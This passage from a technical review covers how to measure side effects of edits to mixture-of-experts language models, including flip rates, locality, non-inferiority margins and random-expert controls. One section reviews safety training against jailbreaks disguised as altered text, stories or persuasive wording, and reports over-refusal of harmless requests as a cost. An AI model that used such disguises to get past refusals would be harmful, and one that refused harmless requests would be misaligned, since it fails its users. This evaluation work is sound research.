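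$$\text{KL}_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\,\bigl(\ln p_t(w) - \ln q_t(w)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{TV}_t = \sum_w \max\bigl(p_t(w) - q_t(w),\; 0\bigr)$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#(\text{positions where } p_t \text{ and } q_t \text{ have different top words})}{T}$$

Averaging $\text{KL}_t$ and $\text{TV}_t$ over the T positions gives the KL divergence and the total variation (TV) for the whole text. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move between words to turn one distribution into the other. The flip rate is the share of positions where the most probable word changes. Two invented edits show how the measures can disagree about "The largest city in Australia is":

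| Model | Sydney | Melbourne | All other words | KL | TV | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| First edit | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Second edit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.2 | No |

The second edit has the higher KL divergence, but only the first produces a wrong answer.

Felicio measured flip rate, total variation and KL on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The flip rate was usually close to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Within one model and one kind of text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of KL, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts.

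KL is averaged over tokens, so two edits with the same mean can cause different numbers of flips. If one edit produces a KL of 0.01 nats on every token and another produces 1 nat on 1% of tokens and none elsewhere, both have a mean of 0.01 nats. By the square-root rule, the first should cause about ten times as many flips. Felicio tested compression and noise, but discrete edits with low exposure are likely to concentrate their changes on a few tokens, as in the second case. A study should therefore report the divergence on exposed tokens separately from the overall mean.

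For questions with known answers, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It helps to keep the two directions apart. For n questions,

$$F_- = \frac{\#(\text{right before, wrong after})}{n}, \qquad F_+ = \frac{\#(\text{wrong before, right after})}{n}$$

and the change in accuracy is $F_+ - F_-$. If an edit breaks 60 of 1,000 answers and corrects 55 others, accuracy falls by only half a point, although 6% of all answers went from right to wrong.

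Every measure has gaps:

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Losses offset by gains, and skills that the task does not need |
| Divergence | Whether the answers became better or worse |
| Perplexity | Failures that appear only when the model writes its own text |
| Right-to-wrong flips | Changes from one wrong answer to another, and lower confidence in right answers |
| Fluency ratings | Well-written falsehoods |
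| Refusals of harmless requests | Evasive replies, and harmful requests that the model now answers |
| Output length | Any change in content, and longer replies that offset shorter ones in the mean |

An edit can reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts in several models with constant outputs. The models kept 92 to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5 to 65% of their score on GSM8K and 0 to 17% of their scores on programming tasks. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) edits facts in a model without experts. Most methods changed accuracy little on items from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Purpose-written items showed clearer differences between the methods.

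Perplexity detects total collapse well, but it can miss other severe damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that changing a single fact can ruin a model. It used a perplexity above 1,000 as the warning sign, and one ruined model reached 7,751. But when Su and colleagues skipped ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 79.3% to zero. Perplexity tests each prediction on text that people wrote, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

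In *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), a model that kept a random half of its experts had better perplexity on held-out text than the complete model, despite being the worse model. It passed seven of eight quick checks for broken output but solved only 31.1% of the programming tasks.

Output length would have revealed the DeepSeek-R1 failure at once, because the damaged model repeated itself up to the length limit on almost every MATH-500 problem. The share of replies that reach the limit is more useful here than the mean length. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) detects repetition with the entropy of the words in the generated text, which is zero if the model repeats a single word. Computing entropy takes less work than having people or another model rate fluency, but nonsense can also have normal entropy.

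Refusals of harmless requests matter most for edits meant to make a model safer. Researchers might test for this by asking the model how to kill a process on a Linux computer, which is harmless but includes the alarming word "kill". They should report refusal rates for both the unedited and edited models, since some models refuse such requests even without the edit.

### Locality tests for stored facts

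Many of these tests come from research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a stored fact. Researchers in that field call the absence of off-target effects locality or specificity. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) credits the measure to work from 2022, among others. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines locality as the expected agreement between the edited and unedited models on inputs outside the scope of the edit. The number of such inputs is practically infinite, so each study has to choose a sample.

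Tests for off-target damage sample facts at very different distances from the edit. One item in CounterFact, a common benchmark, teaches the model the false fact that Google owns Bing Videos, then tests whether the model still assigns OneDrive to Microsoft. One item in ZsRE, another benchmark, changes the university that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended, then tests the model on a fact about an actor in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. Both results count toward a score called specificity, although the CounterFact item tests a similar fact and the ZsRE item tests an unrelated one. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) covers several distances for each edit. If an edit makes Lionel Messi a basketball player, his nationality should stay the same, and so should the model's accuracy on questions about everyday physics.

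A perfect locality score can also be meaningless, because an edit that has no effect automatically scores 100%. For this reason, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) disregards locality results for methods that rarely succeed. Exact-match scores can also be too coarse. *CounterMoral* (2026) found the same exact-match score for every method it compared, despite real differences between them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) therefore adds the KL divergence and the overlap between the most probable words before and after the edit.

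### Tracking routes after an edit

Gu and colleagues brought these tests to mixture-of-experts models and added a measure of rerouting. Their edits change the weights inside experts, so they are not discrete, but they can disturb later routers in the same way. For each later layer, the researchers compare the set of selected experts before and after the edit:

$$\text{routing similarity} = \frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}$$

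With eight experts per token, replacing one gives 7/9, or 78%, and replacing two gives 6/10, or 60%.

To keep the routes stable, MoEEdit records what happens inside each expert on a large sample of text on which the model's behavior should not change. It then removes every part of the weight change that would noticeably alter the expert's output on that sample (a null-space projection). Later routers should therefore receive almost the same hidden states as before the edit.

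They made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured routing similarity on unedited facts from the same dataset. The last column of the table converts the figure for layers 11–20 into a rough number of experts kept.

| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 31–40 | Experts kept, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 31.0% | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight change | 48.8% | 53.5% | 5.2 |
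| AdaLoRA (small added matrices) | 16.4% | 26.6% | 2.3 |
| UnKE (an editor for models without experts) | 49.9% | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.6% | 73.5% | 6.8 |
| MoEEdit | 87.0% | 90.2% | 7.4 |

Editing one set of facts with ordinary fine-tuning thus replaced more than half of the experts the model used for other facts. Even MoEEdit causes more rerouting than the numerical noise Ma and colleagues measured when comparing two programs. If each differing decision swapped one expert, the similarity between the two programs' expert choices was about 98%.

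MoEEdit also did best on locality. On CounterFact's near variants, the unedited model ranked the original answer above the new one 84.5% of the time. After 1,000 edits, the figure was 81.0% with MoEEdit and 41.4 to 71.5% with the other four methods. Stable routing may explain the difference, but three of those four methods apparently edited different layers in the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't establish this. The test without projection reports only routing, so it can't show how much the projection helps preserve locality. Reusing the unedited model's routes would directly test the effect of routing. The score also compares only two answers, so it would miss a switch to a third answer, such as from Microsoft to Apple.

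In *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one earlier method designed specifically to edit facts in mixture-of-experts models, MoEEdit. Their own method is up to six times faster, with comparable success and specificity.

The projection has no direct equivalent for discrete edits, because shutting out an expert removes its output from every token it serves. The similarity measure carries over easily. Researchers should leave out the edited layers, where the edit changes the selection by design, and calculate the same figure for matched random edits. They should also measure the output, for example with total variation, because routing similarity counts the loss of an expert with 2% of the gate weight the same as the loss of one with 40%.

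## When does an unchanged test score show that an edit is harmless?

An edit can damage a model without causing a statistically significant drop in its test score if the test has too few questions. For example, a half-point drop on a broad knowledge test may reflect real damage even when chance alone could explain it.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

If both versions of a model answer the same n questions, only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Let b be the number of answers that the edit breaks and c the number it corrects. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if the edit has no true effect on accuracy, the standard error depends only on n and the flip rate p:

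$$\hat\delta = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad p = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

With 1,000 questions and 5% flips, the standard error of the score change is √(0.05/1,000) = 0.0071, or 0.7 points. If the two versions were given different questions, it would be 2.2 points for a model that is right half the time. Even with the same questions, a true loss of one point is only 1.4 standard errors, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss it 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,100 questions.

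Suppose the edit breaks 30 answers and corrects 20. In the exact test that Kübler and colleagues recommend, the p-value is the chance of getting at least 30 heads in 50 fair coin tosses, which is 10%. The drop is therefore not significant, although the best estimate is still a loss of one point.

A smaller test makes it easier to report no significant drop. With 100 questions and the same flip rate, the test would miss a true loss of three points about 62% of the time.

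Related questions make the problem worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error of a model's score on one reading test tripled after he accounted for questions that shared a passage. The correction may be smaller for a paired difference. Averaging several answers to each question helps if the model's answers vary from run to run. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

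### Gains and losses that cancel

An edit that breaks 50 answers and corrects 50 others leaves accuracy unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects public results for compressed models and their originals and compares them question by question. Accuracy was identical in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145, some answers had changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and 34 others went from wrong to right. A significance test on those counts correctly gives p = 1, because there is no evidence of a net loss.

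Some answers flip without any edit. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same Llama model or switched its software or hardware, 1.3 to 2.8% of answers flipped. Researchers therefore need to compare an edit's flip rate with the rate from rerunning the unedited model. A much higher rate doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, since one compressed version flipped 8.7% of answers with no measurable loss of accuracy.

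The balance between corrected and broken answers also helps show whether an edit is harmless. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* points out that a wrong answer that changes at random on a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of becoming right. If an edit switched 10% of answers at random in a model with 70% accuracy, it would break 7% of all answers and correct 1%. Nearly equal gains and losses suggest that most changes occur where the model was already undecided between two options. That is less worrying than the loss of a skill, but researchers should still read the broken answers. If most of them concern one subject, the model has become worse at that subject even though its average score is unchanged.

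### Naming the tolerable loss first

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, which the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft, describes in terms of a confidence interval. Before the trial, the researchers name the largest loss they would tolerate, the margin Δ. The new drug passes only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −Δ:

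$$\hat\delta - 1.96\,\text{SE} > -\Delta$$

Having too few questions now makes it harder to show that the edit is harmless, because it widens the interval. The table applies both tests to two invented edits and to a real case from Kübler and colleagues, in which a Llama model stores and processes its attention data at lower precision.

| Comparison | Questions | Change in points | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Passes a 2-point margin? |
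|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit breaks 25, corrects 25 | 1,000 | 0.0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| Edit breaks 30, corrects 20 | 1,000 | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 | No | No |
| Llama with lower precision | 25,282 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The Llama model is almost certainly worse than the original, but by less than two points. The second edit produced no significant drop in the measured score, but the true drop may be more than two points.

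For an 80% chance of passing when the edit has no true effect, the number of questions must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2 p$$

| Margin | 2% flips | 5% flips | 12% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 390 | 980 | 2,350 |
| 1 point | 1,570 | 3,920 | 9,420 |
| 0.5 points | 6,280 | 15,700 | 37,700 |

If the edit truly costs half the margin, the researcher needs four times as many questions.

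Singh gives similar tables for equivalence, which also requires that the model has not improved by more than the margin. For the median flip rate of 12% and a two-point margin, Singh recommends 1,855 questions for an 80% chance of success. Singh's numbers are correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test at the 5% level, but equivalence requires passing two tests, one in each direction. With 1,855 questions, the chance of passing both is only 60%, and raising it to 80% would take nearly 40% more questions.

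An edit usually needs several held-out tests, such as near variants, mathematics and harmless requests. Each test should have its own margin, and the edit should have to pass all of them, because a pooled average can hide a loss on one. An edit with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

### Who should set the margin?

*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), which tests a method for shortening prompts, shows how the choice of margin can decide the result of a non-inferiority test. A judge model scored 121 pairs of answers on a 15-point scale. The difference in scores was not significant (p = 0.21), and the method passed the non-inferiority test with a margin of one point, fixed beforehand (p = 0.010). The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.35 points, so the method would have failed on the same data with a margin of half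 a point.

The European Medicines Agency wants the margin for a comparison of this kind to be based on how much loss of benefit patients can tolerate, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. It rejects margins chosen to keep the trial to a practical size, and strongly discourages changing the margin afterwards. For edits to language models, the people responsible for the model's use should set the margin, with advice from people its errors would affect, because the researcher who developed the edit has an interest in a wide margin.

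A loss of two or three points may be acceptable in a laboratory test of whether an edit works at all. In a service that answers a million factual questions a day, a one-point loss means 10,000 more wrong answers. For questions about drug doses, even a tenth of a point may be too much, but showing that the loss is smaller than that would take about 390,000 questions at a 5% flip rate. A researcher without a test that large should report that the available tests cannot show the edit to be harmless enough.

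In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved a model's hazardous biological knowledge into added experts and then deleted those experts. Accuracy on a test of that knowledge fell by 48.4 points, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, changed by less than 3 points. That may be a good tradeoff for a public model, but a loss of nearly 3 points would exceed a two-point margin. In the related field of model compression, Singh examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had named a margin in advance.

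Small losses can also add up across edits. If a developer makes ten edits and compares each new version only with the previous one, each edit could pass a one-point margin while the model loses almost ten points in total. The developer should always compare each new version with the original model as well.

### Could the test have detected damage?

Because a poor test makes two models look alike, it makes improvement harder to show but non-inferiority easier. The European Medicines Agency therefore asks researchers to show that their non-inferiority trial could have detected a difference, a property it calls assay sensitivity.

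The simplest way to check a held-out test is to run it on an edit known to do harm. Skipping the three super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, more than halved its accuracy on school mathematics. If the held-out score barely changes after that edit, an unchanged score after another edit is little evidence that the other edit is harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier instrument by Kaplan that combined positive controls of this kind with a comparison of two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists.

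Automatic scoring needs checking too. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and accuracy on the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An edit that changes how a model formats its answers could therefore appear to damage its mathematical ability, or hide real damage.

### Random edits on the same held-out tests

Even a well-supported finding that an edit is harmless may not depend on which experts were chosen. *From Observation to Intervention* found that removing seven of the eight active experts at layer 7 of OLMoE barely raised the loss, so almost any edit there would probably be found harmless. Such an edit may be safe to use, but its harmlessness is not evidence that the method found experts with a narrow function.

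Random edits can also do noticeable damage. In the cross-lingual study described earlier, shutting out random sets of experts changed 5% of GLM's correct answers to wrong ones. If a targeted edit damaged unrelated answers at the same rate, the number of experts removed would be enough to explain the damage.

The matched random edits should therefore be tested on the same held-out questions as the target edit. If 19 of 20 random edits stay within the same margin, the target edit would be expected to do so too. If only three do, the choice of experts probably matters for sparing other abilities, and the rank-based p-value described earlier can test this.

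Comparing the losses directly is better than counting passes. If the targeted edit loses 0.8 points and a random edit loses 1.0, each with an interval of ±1.1 points, the intervals extend to losses of 1.9 and 2.1 points. Only the targeted edit then passes a two-point margin, although the two losses differ by just 0.2 points.

### Retraining random experts to refuse

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their targeted edit with a random baseline. The baseline matched the edit on the main test but did far more damage elsewhere. The edit is not discrete, since it changes the weights inside selected experts, but the comparison works the same way.

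They wanted models to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker disguises them. They paired requests that the model refused with disguised versions that it answered. They made the disguised versions by altering the text, embedding the request in a story, or wording it persuasively. They then looked for experts that ran more often on the disguised versions, and trained only those experts, about 10 to 15% of the total, to refuse. Next they trained the router to send disguised requests along the same routes as undisguised ones, and repeated both training steps for three rounds. As a control, they applied the same procedure to an equal number of randomly chosen experts.

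In all three OLMoE runs, targeted and random selection of experts both produced harmless replies to 100% of the test requests that used the training disguise. The other tests gave very different results. The paper reports the random results as differences from the targeted ones, so each random percentage in the table is the sum of the two. Each cell shows the targeted result first, then the random one. The other disguise is the story, except in the runs trained on stories, where it is altered text.

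| Model and training disguise | Harmless replies to another disguise | Harmless requests refused | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, altered text | 18 / 96 | 12 / 34 | 74 / 60 |
| OLMoE, story | 38 / 99 | 12 / 84 | 73 / 42 |
| OLMoE, persuasion | 58 / 98 | 24 / 93 | 71 / 53 |
| Qwen3, altered text | 50 / 100 | 12 / 36 | 86 / 78 |
| Qwen3, story | 2 / 100 | 9 / 60 | 87 / 74 |
| Qwen3, persuasion | 6 / 100 | 16 / 59 | 84 / 76 |

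The unedited OLMoE refused 17% of harmless requests, and the unedited Qwen3 refused 5%. Compared with targeted selection, random selection raised refusals of these requests by 22 to 72 points and lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 8 to 31 points. MMLU scores would not have revealed either effect in OLMoE, which scored 38% before the edit and 38 to 44% after training random experts.

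Liang and colleagues argue that random selection succeeds mainly by disturbing the routing, while their method repairs the experts responsible. As evidence, they forced the original routes on a model whose weights they had all retrained, and harmless replies fell from about 100% to between 54% and 61%. With their own method, the figure stayed at 94% or higher. They do not report this test for randomly selected experts, so their explanation of why random selection works is still a guess.

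The table suggests a simpler explanation, that training random experts taught the models to refuse almost anything that looked suspicious. Random selection protected 40 to 98 points better against disguises that were absent from training. The two methods therefore differ in how strongly they push the model towards refusal, and the comparison does not show which does less damage for the same protection.

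Depth may contribute to the difference. In OLMoE, 86 to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of 16 layers, while a random draw from the whole network would put about a quarter there. The paper describes a random set with the same number of experts but does not mention matching them by layer.

Another control in the paper is weaker than it looks. Restoring the original weights of the selected experts cut harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring equally many random experts cut them only to 92%. But expert training had changed only the selected experts, so restoring any other expert changes nothing. A random 10 to 15% of experts would include about 10 to 15% of the trained ones, so if the effect is proportional, restoring them should lower the rate by 7 to 10 points, which matches the observed drop of 8. The test confirms that the retrained weights produce the refusals,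 but not that these experts were responsible for the original weakness.

The best evidence for targeted selection comes from a run trained on all three disguises. After that training, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 98 to 100% of requests under every disguise, refused 24% of harmless requests and scored 72% on TruthfulQA. That is at least as much protection as random selection gave in the table, with less damage. However, the random experts were trained on only one disguise at a time, and the more varied training may have made the model refuse more selectively. Training random experts on all three disguises would show whether targeted selection helped.

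### Comparing losses at equal gain

It is fairer to compare the two edits at several strengths. For a discrete edit, the researcher can vary the number of experts, the size of the change to their routing scores or the share of tokens on which the edit applies. For retraining, she can vary the number of training steps. She then plots each version's off-target loss against its on-target gain. The target edit is more selective if its curve lies below the control's.

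In this invented example, the gain is the increase in corrected errors and the loss is the drop in accuracy on a held-out test, both in points:

| Experts edited | Target: gain | Target: loss | Random: gain | Random: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 10 | 1.1 | 17 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 17 | 2.9 | 24 | 6.5 |

With 16 experts, the random edit does almost three times as much damage as the targeted one, but it is also a stronger edit. At the same gain, the two edits cause nearly equal losses (1.1 and 1.2 at a gain of 10 points, 2.9 and 3.0 at a gain of 17).

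Dividing gain by loss would not solve the problem, because loss often grows faster than gain as an edit gets stronger. The target's ratio falls from 12 with 8 experts to 6 with 32, so a weak version of almost any edit would look better than a strong version of another.

When the gains do not line up exactly, the researcher can interpolate between neighbouring points. If the gains at two strengths are g₁ and g₂ and the losses are L₁ and L₂, the loss at a gain g between them is approximately

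$$L(g) = L_1 + \frac{g-g_1}{g_2-g_1}\,(L_2-L_1)$$

She should choose g in advance and draw a separate curve for each random set, since an average curve would hide the spread. Resampling the questions and recalculating both curves gives a confidence interval for the difference in loss.

The on-target scores must also leave room to improve. In the OLMoE runs, both methods reached 100% on the disguise used in training, but this doesn't show that they gained equally, because a model that has only just learned to refuse every test request scores the same as one that refuses nearly everything. Liang and colleagues varied the number of experts for their targeted method but don't show the same variation for random selection. Stopping both kinds of training earlier, while the scores were still below 100%, would have allowed a comparison at equal gain.

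Sometimes the random edits never reach the targeted edit's gain at any strength. The randomly permuted masks in *MASCing*, for example, mostly failed to improve the target behaviour at all. The researcher can then report the highest gain that any random edit reached and compare off-target losses up to that gain. Above it there is no random control, so the researcher has to judge the targeted edit's off-target loss against the margin alone.

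## Which published claims lack these controls?

Papers about editing experts usually claim both that the method improves the model's output (usefulness) and that the chosen experts are responsible for the improvement (localization). They often rest both claims on the same result. To support the usefulness claim, researchers have to compare the edited model with the unedited one and with simpler methods, on new data, and look for damage elsewhere. The localization claim also requires comparing the chosen experts with matched random alternatives.

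The table lists the controls in nine papers from 2025 and 2026. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the only one not discussed earlier, introduced RICE, a method that multiplies the gate weights of two experts to improve reasoning. The nine papers are not a representative sample, so the table can't show how common each gap is. The SteerMoE row refers to the version published at ICLR 2026, and the RICE row to the preprint. The lower six rows cover only the experiments described in earlier sections, and a dash in those rows means the control was not assessed.

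| Study | Random choice | Match in number | Match in usage | Match in magnitude | Separate validation data | Off-target tests | Off-target tests of the random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues (SteerMoE), faithfulness | Not reported | Only with another ranking | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | One control task | Not reported |
| *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* | In words only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | English scores | Not reported |
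| Wang and colleagues (RICE) | One pair | Yes | Not reported | Same multiplier only | Yes | 50 instructions, science questions | Not reported |
| Cross-lingual study | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | No | Other questions | Yes |
| te Lintelo and colleagues (MASCing) | Yes | Yes, also by layer | Not reported | Size of the push on scores | – | – | – |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | – | KL divergence | KL divergence |
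| *Routes of Reasoning* | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Active on the same prompt | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Yoon and colleagues, retrained router | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | – | Not reported |

"Partly" means that the researchers used other data to find the experts but do not name separate data for choosing how many experts to edit or how strongly to edit them. Matching for usage is the rarest control. Only Lu and colleagues compared the target with other experts that were active on the same prompts.

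### Following a document

In its faithfulness experiments, SteerMoE makes a model answer from a supplied document instead of from memory. Fayyaz and colleagues ran questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without the passage containing the answer, and compared which experts ran on the question's words. They then blocked experts that ran more often without the passage, 500 of them in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In four of the six models, they also forced the model to use five or ten experts that ran more often with the passage.

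They tested the models on five other datasets. In some, the document contains a false statement, such as "Google developed the iPod", and a faithful model should repeat it. In others, the document lacks the answer or several documents disagree, and the model should point this out. The table gives percent accuracy before and after the edit. The second column is the average over all five datasets, and the last column is MCTest, the control task.

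| Model | Mean of five tests | False statements (MQuAKE) | Answer missing | MCTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.8 → 68.6 | 81 → 97 | 47 → 59 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2 → 66.8 | 83 → 97 | 37 → 43 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.4 → 63.6 | 75 → 91 | 28 → 24 | 96 → 92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 44.6 → 52.8 | 39 → 60 | 29 → 39 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.6 → 60.8 | 47 → 74 | 49 → 28 | 95 → 88 |
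| OLMoE | 62.6 → 65.8 | 97 → 94 | 26 → 38 | 84 → 83 |

Accuracy rose in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence that the method works for this purpose. Mixtral had the largest gain (27 points) and the largest loss (21 points). After the edit, it followed false statements much more often but was much less likely to report that a document lacked the answer.

A random control matters here because general damage to the model could also make it look more faithful. Repeating a false statement requires copying a word from the context, while contradicting it requires recalling a fact. If shutting out experts harms recall more than copying, almost any large edit will increase apparent faithfulness. In the cross-lingual study, random sets of at most 25 experts eliminated about 5% of correct answers, and SteerMoE shuts out 500 experts.

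The paper does not test randomly chosen experts for faithfulness, but it does compare two rankings using the same number of experts. Shutting out the top 500 experts by risk difference raised Qwen3's accuracy on MQuAKE from 81% to 97%. Shutting out the top 500 by log-odds ratio, a relative measure, raised it only to 82%, and with 1,000 experts accuracy fell to 78%. The number of experts therefore can't explain the gain. How often the experts are used still could, because the second set of 500 may include many rarely used experts, in which case shutting it out removed far fewer selections. Comparing against random sets matched for usage would test this.

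By contrast, the ICLR version's safety experiments compare the chosen experts in one model with three random sets of the same size, and only the chosen experts had an effect.

Fayyaz and colleagues use only one control task for faithfulness, MCTest, which consists of multiple-choice questions about a short story that the model can read. They use it to check general question answering and report minimal impact, although Mixtral lost seven points and GPT-OSS-20B lost four. The larger problem is that MCTest measures the same behaviour that the edit promotes, answering from a supplied text. The edit removes experts that run when there is no document, so it is most likely to harm the model's answers to questions without one. Ordinary trivia questions would have tested for this.

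The paper also reports fluency, which another language model rated from 1 to 5. Its charts include these ratings for the safety edits but not for the faithfulness edits. The rating model was instructed to ignore factual accuracy and whether the text completed its task, so a high rating shows only that the edited model still wrote fluent text.

### Using English experts in other languages

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports smaller gains and makes a more ambitious claim about their cause. The researchers found that models use similar experts for different languages in their middle layers, and that a language's accuracy tends to be higher when its routing there is closer to English. They then looked for experts that run much more often on English mathematics or medical text than on general English text. When the model worked in another language, they raised these experts'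 scores. The milder version of the edit is

$$z_e \leftarrow z_e + \lambda\, s(z)$$

where s(z) is the standard deviation of the layer's scores and λ is 0.5. The stronger version forces the expert in. They edited between 2 and 23 experts per model and task. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Model | Mathematics, ten other languages | Mathematics, English | Medicine, 13 other languages | Medicine, English |
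|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0 | 95.2 → 94.8 | 68.2 → 69.1 | 82.4 → 83.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9 | 88.0 → 85.6 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 75.5 → 75.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 → 71.5 | 89.6 → 89.2 | 63.8 → 64.5 | 79.0 → 78.1 |

All six averages for other languages rose. The researchers describe the gains as statistically significant across languages, but the mathematics test uses the same 250 problems in every language, so the answers may not be independent. If the edit flipped 10% of Qwen3's answers between right and wrong and all 2,500 answers were independent, the standard error of the change would be 0.6 points, and a gain of 1.5 points would be convincing. A correlation of 0.2 between translations of the same problem would raise the standard error to 1.1 points, which is too large for that gain to be convincing.

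Tuning could explain part of gains this small. The researchers adjusted the layers, the strength and the cut-off for selecting experts for each model. They report that using layers slightly outside the chosen range lowered accuracy, and they don't mention a separate set of problems for tuning.

The paper reports that random or slightly suboptimal changes to the router generally make the model worse, but it gives no figures. The random baselines it describes shut experts out, whereas the successful edit boosts them, so the comparison varies both the operation and the choice of experts.

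Even boosting randomly chosen experts would be a weak control if the choice ignored how often each expert normally runs, because forcing in a rarely used expert disturbs more tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers forced in experts that ran on as little as 35% of English mathematics tokens, while the average expert runs on 12.5% of tokens. A fair control would be an expert from the same layer that runs as often on mathematics but also runs often on general text.

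The researchers conclude that models do worse in other languages partly because they fail to use the experts they use in English. Their layer comparison fits this explanation, since boosting helped only in the middle layers, where languages share experts, but it does not show that these particular experts are needed. The English scores are also a limited off-target test, because the model already selects the boosted experts most readily in English. A test of translation or general conversation would be more likely to reveal damage.

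### Two experts for reasoning

RICE starts from the special marker that a reasoning model writes before it begins to think. Wang and colleagues looked for experts that run at this marker and rarely elsewhere. Suppose a model writes M answers with T tokens in total, and an expert runs at k of the M opening markers and on K tokens overall. Its association with the marker is

$$\text{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2 (k/M) + \log_2 (T/K)}{\log_2 (T/k)}$$

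With 30 answers of 9,000 tokens each, an expert that runs at all 30 markers and nowhere else scores 1. An expert that runs at all 30 markers and on 3.1% of all tokens, the average in DeepSeek-R1, scores 0.38. The final ranking subtracts the expert's association with the end-of-thinking marker and with the word "Alternatively", which often introduces a change of approach.

The top two experts in DeepSeek-R1 were expert 182 in layer 39 and expert 126 in layer 29. Whenever the router selects one of them, RICE multiplies its gate weight by 64 without rescaling the others. If all eight selected experts start with equal weights, the total weight in the layer rises from 1 to almost 9. The edit doesn't change which experts the router selects in that layer, so it is not strictly a discrete edit, but it raises the same question of whether the choice of experts matters.

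The random control is one pair of experts, tested at nine multipliers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The unedited model solved 73.3% of them. The random pair's best score was 76.7%, while the chosen pair reached about 83% at four multipliers. This comparison matches the number of experts edited, but the paper does not report how often either pair ran. The ranking favours experts that are idle on most tokens, so the random pair may well have run more often than the chosen one. Using the same multiplier also does not match the two edits in magnitude.

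Wang and colleagues tried 45 settings, combining sets of one to five experts with nine multipliers, and selected the best on the same 30 problems, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The random pair's nine scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points. About 30 of the 45 settings did no obvious damage. If these all had the unedited model's true accuracy and their scores had the same standard deviation, the best would on average score nine or ten points above that accuracy. The actual gain was ten points. However, four high scores for one pair are more than we would expect by chance, so that pair may have had a real effect on these problems.

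AIME 2025 is a better test of the gain because it played no part in the search. Wang and colleagues tested the model on it with greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token and gives one answer per problem. They also tested it with sampling, where the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged 16 answers per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent, without and with RICE.

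| Model and test | Greedy, one answer | Sampled, mean of 16 answers |
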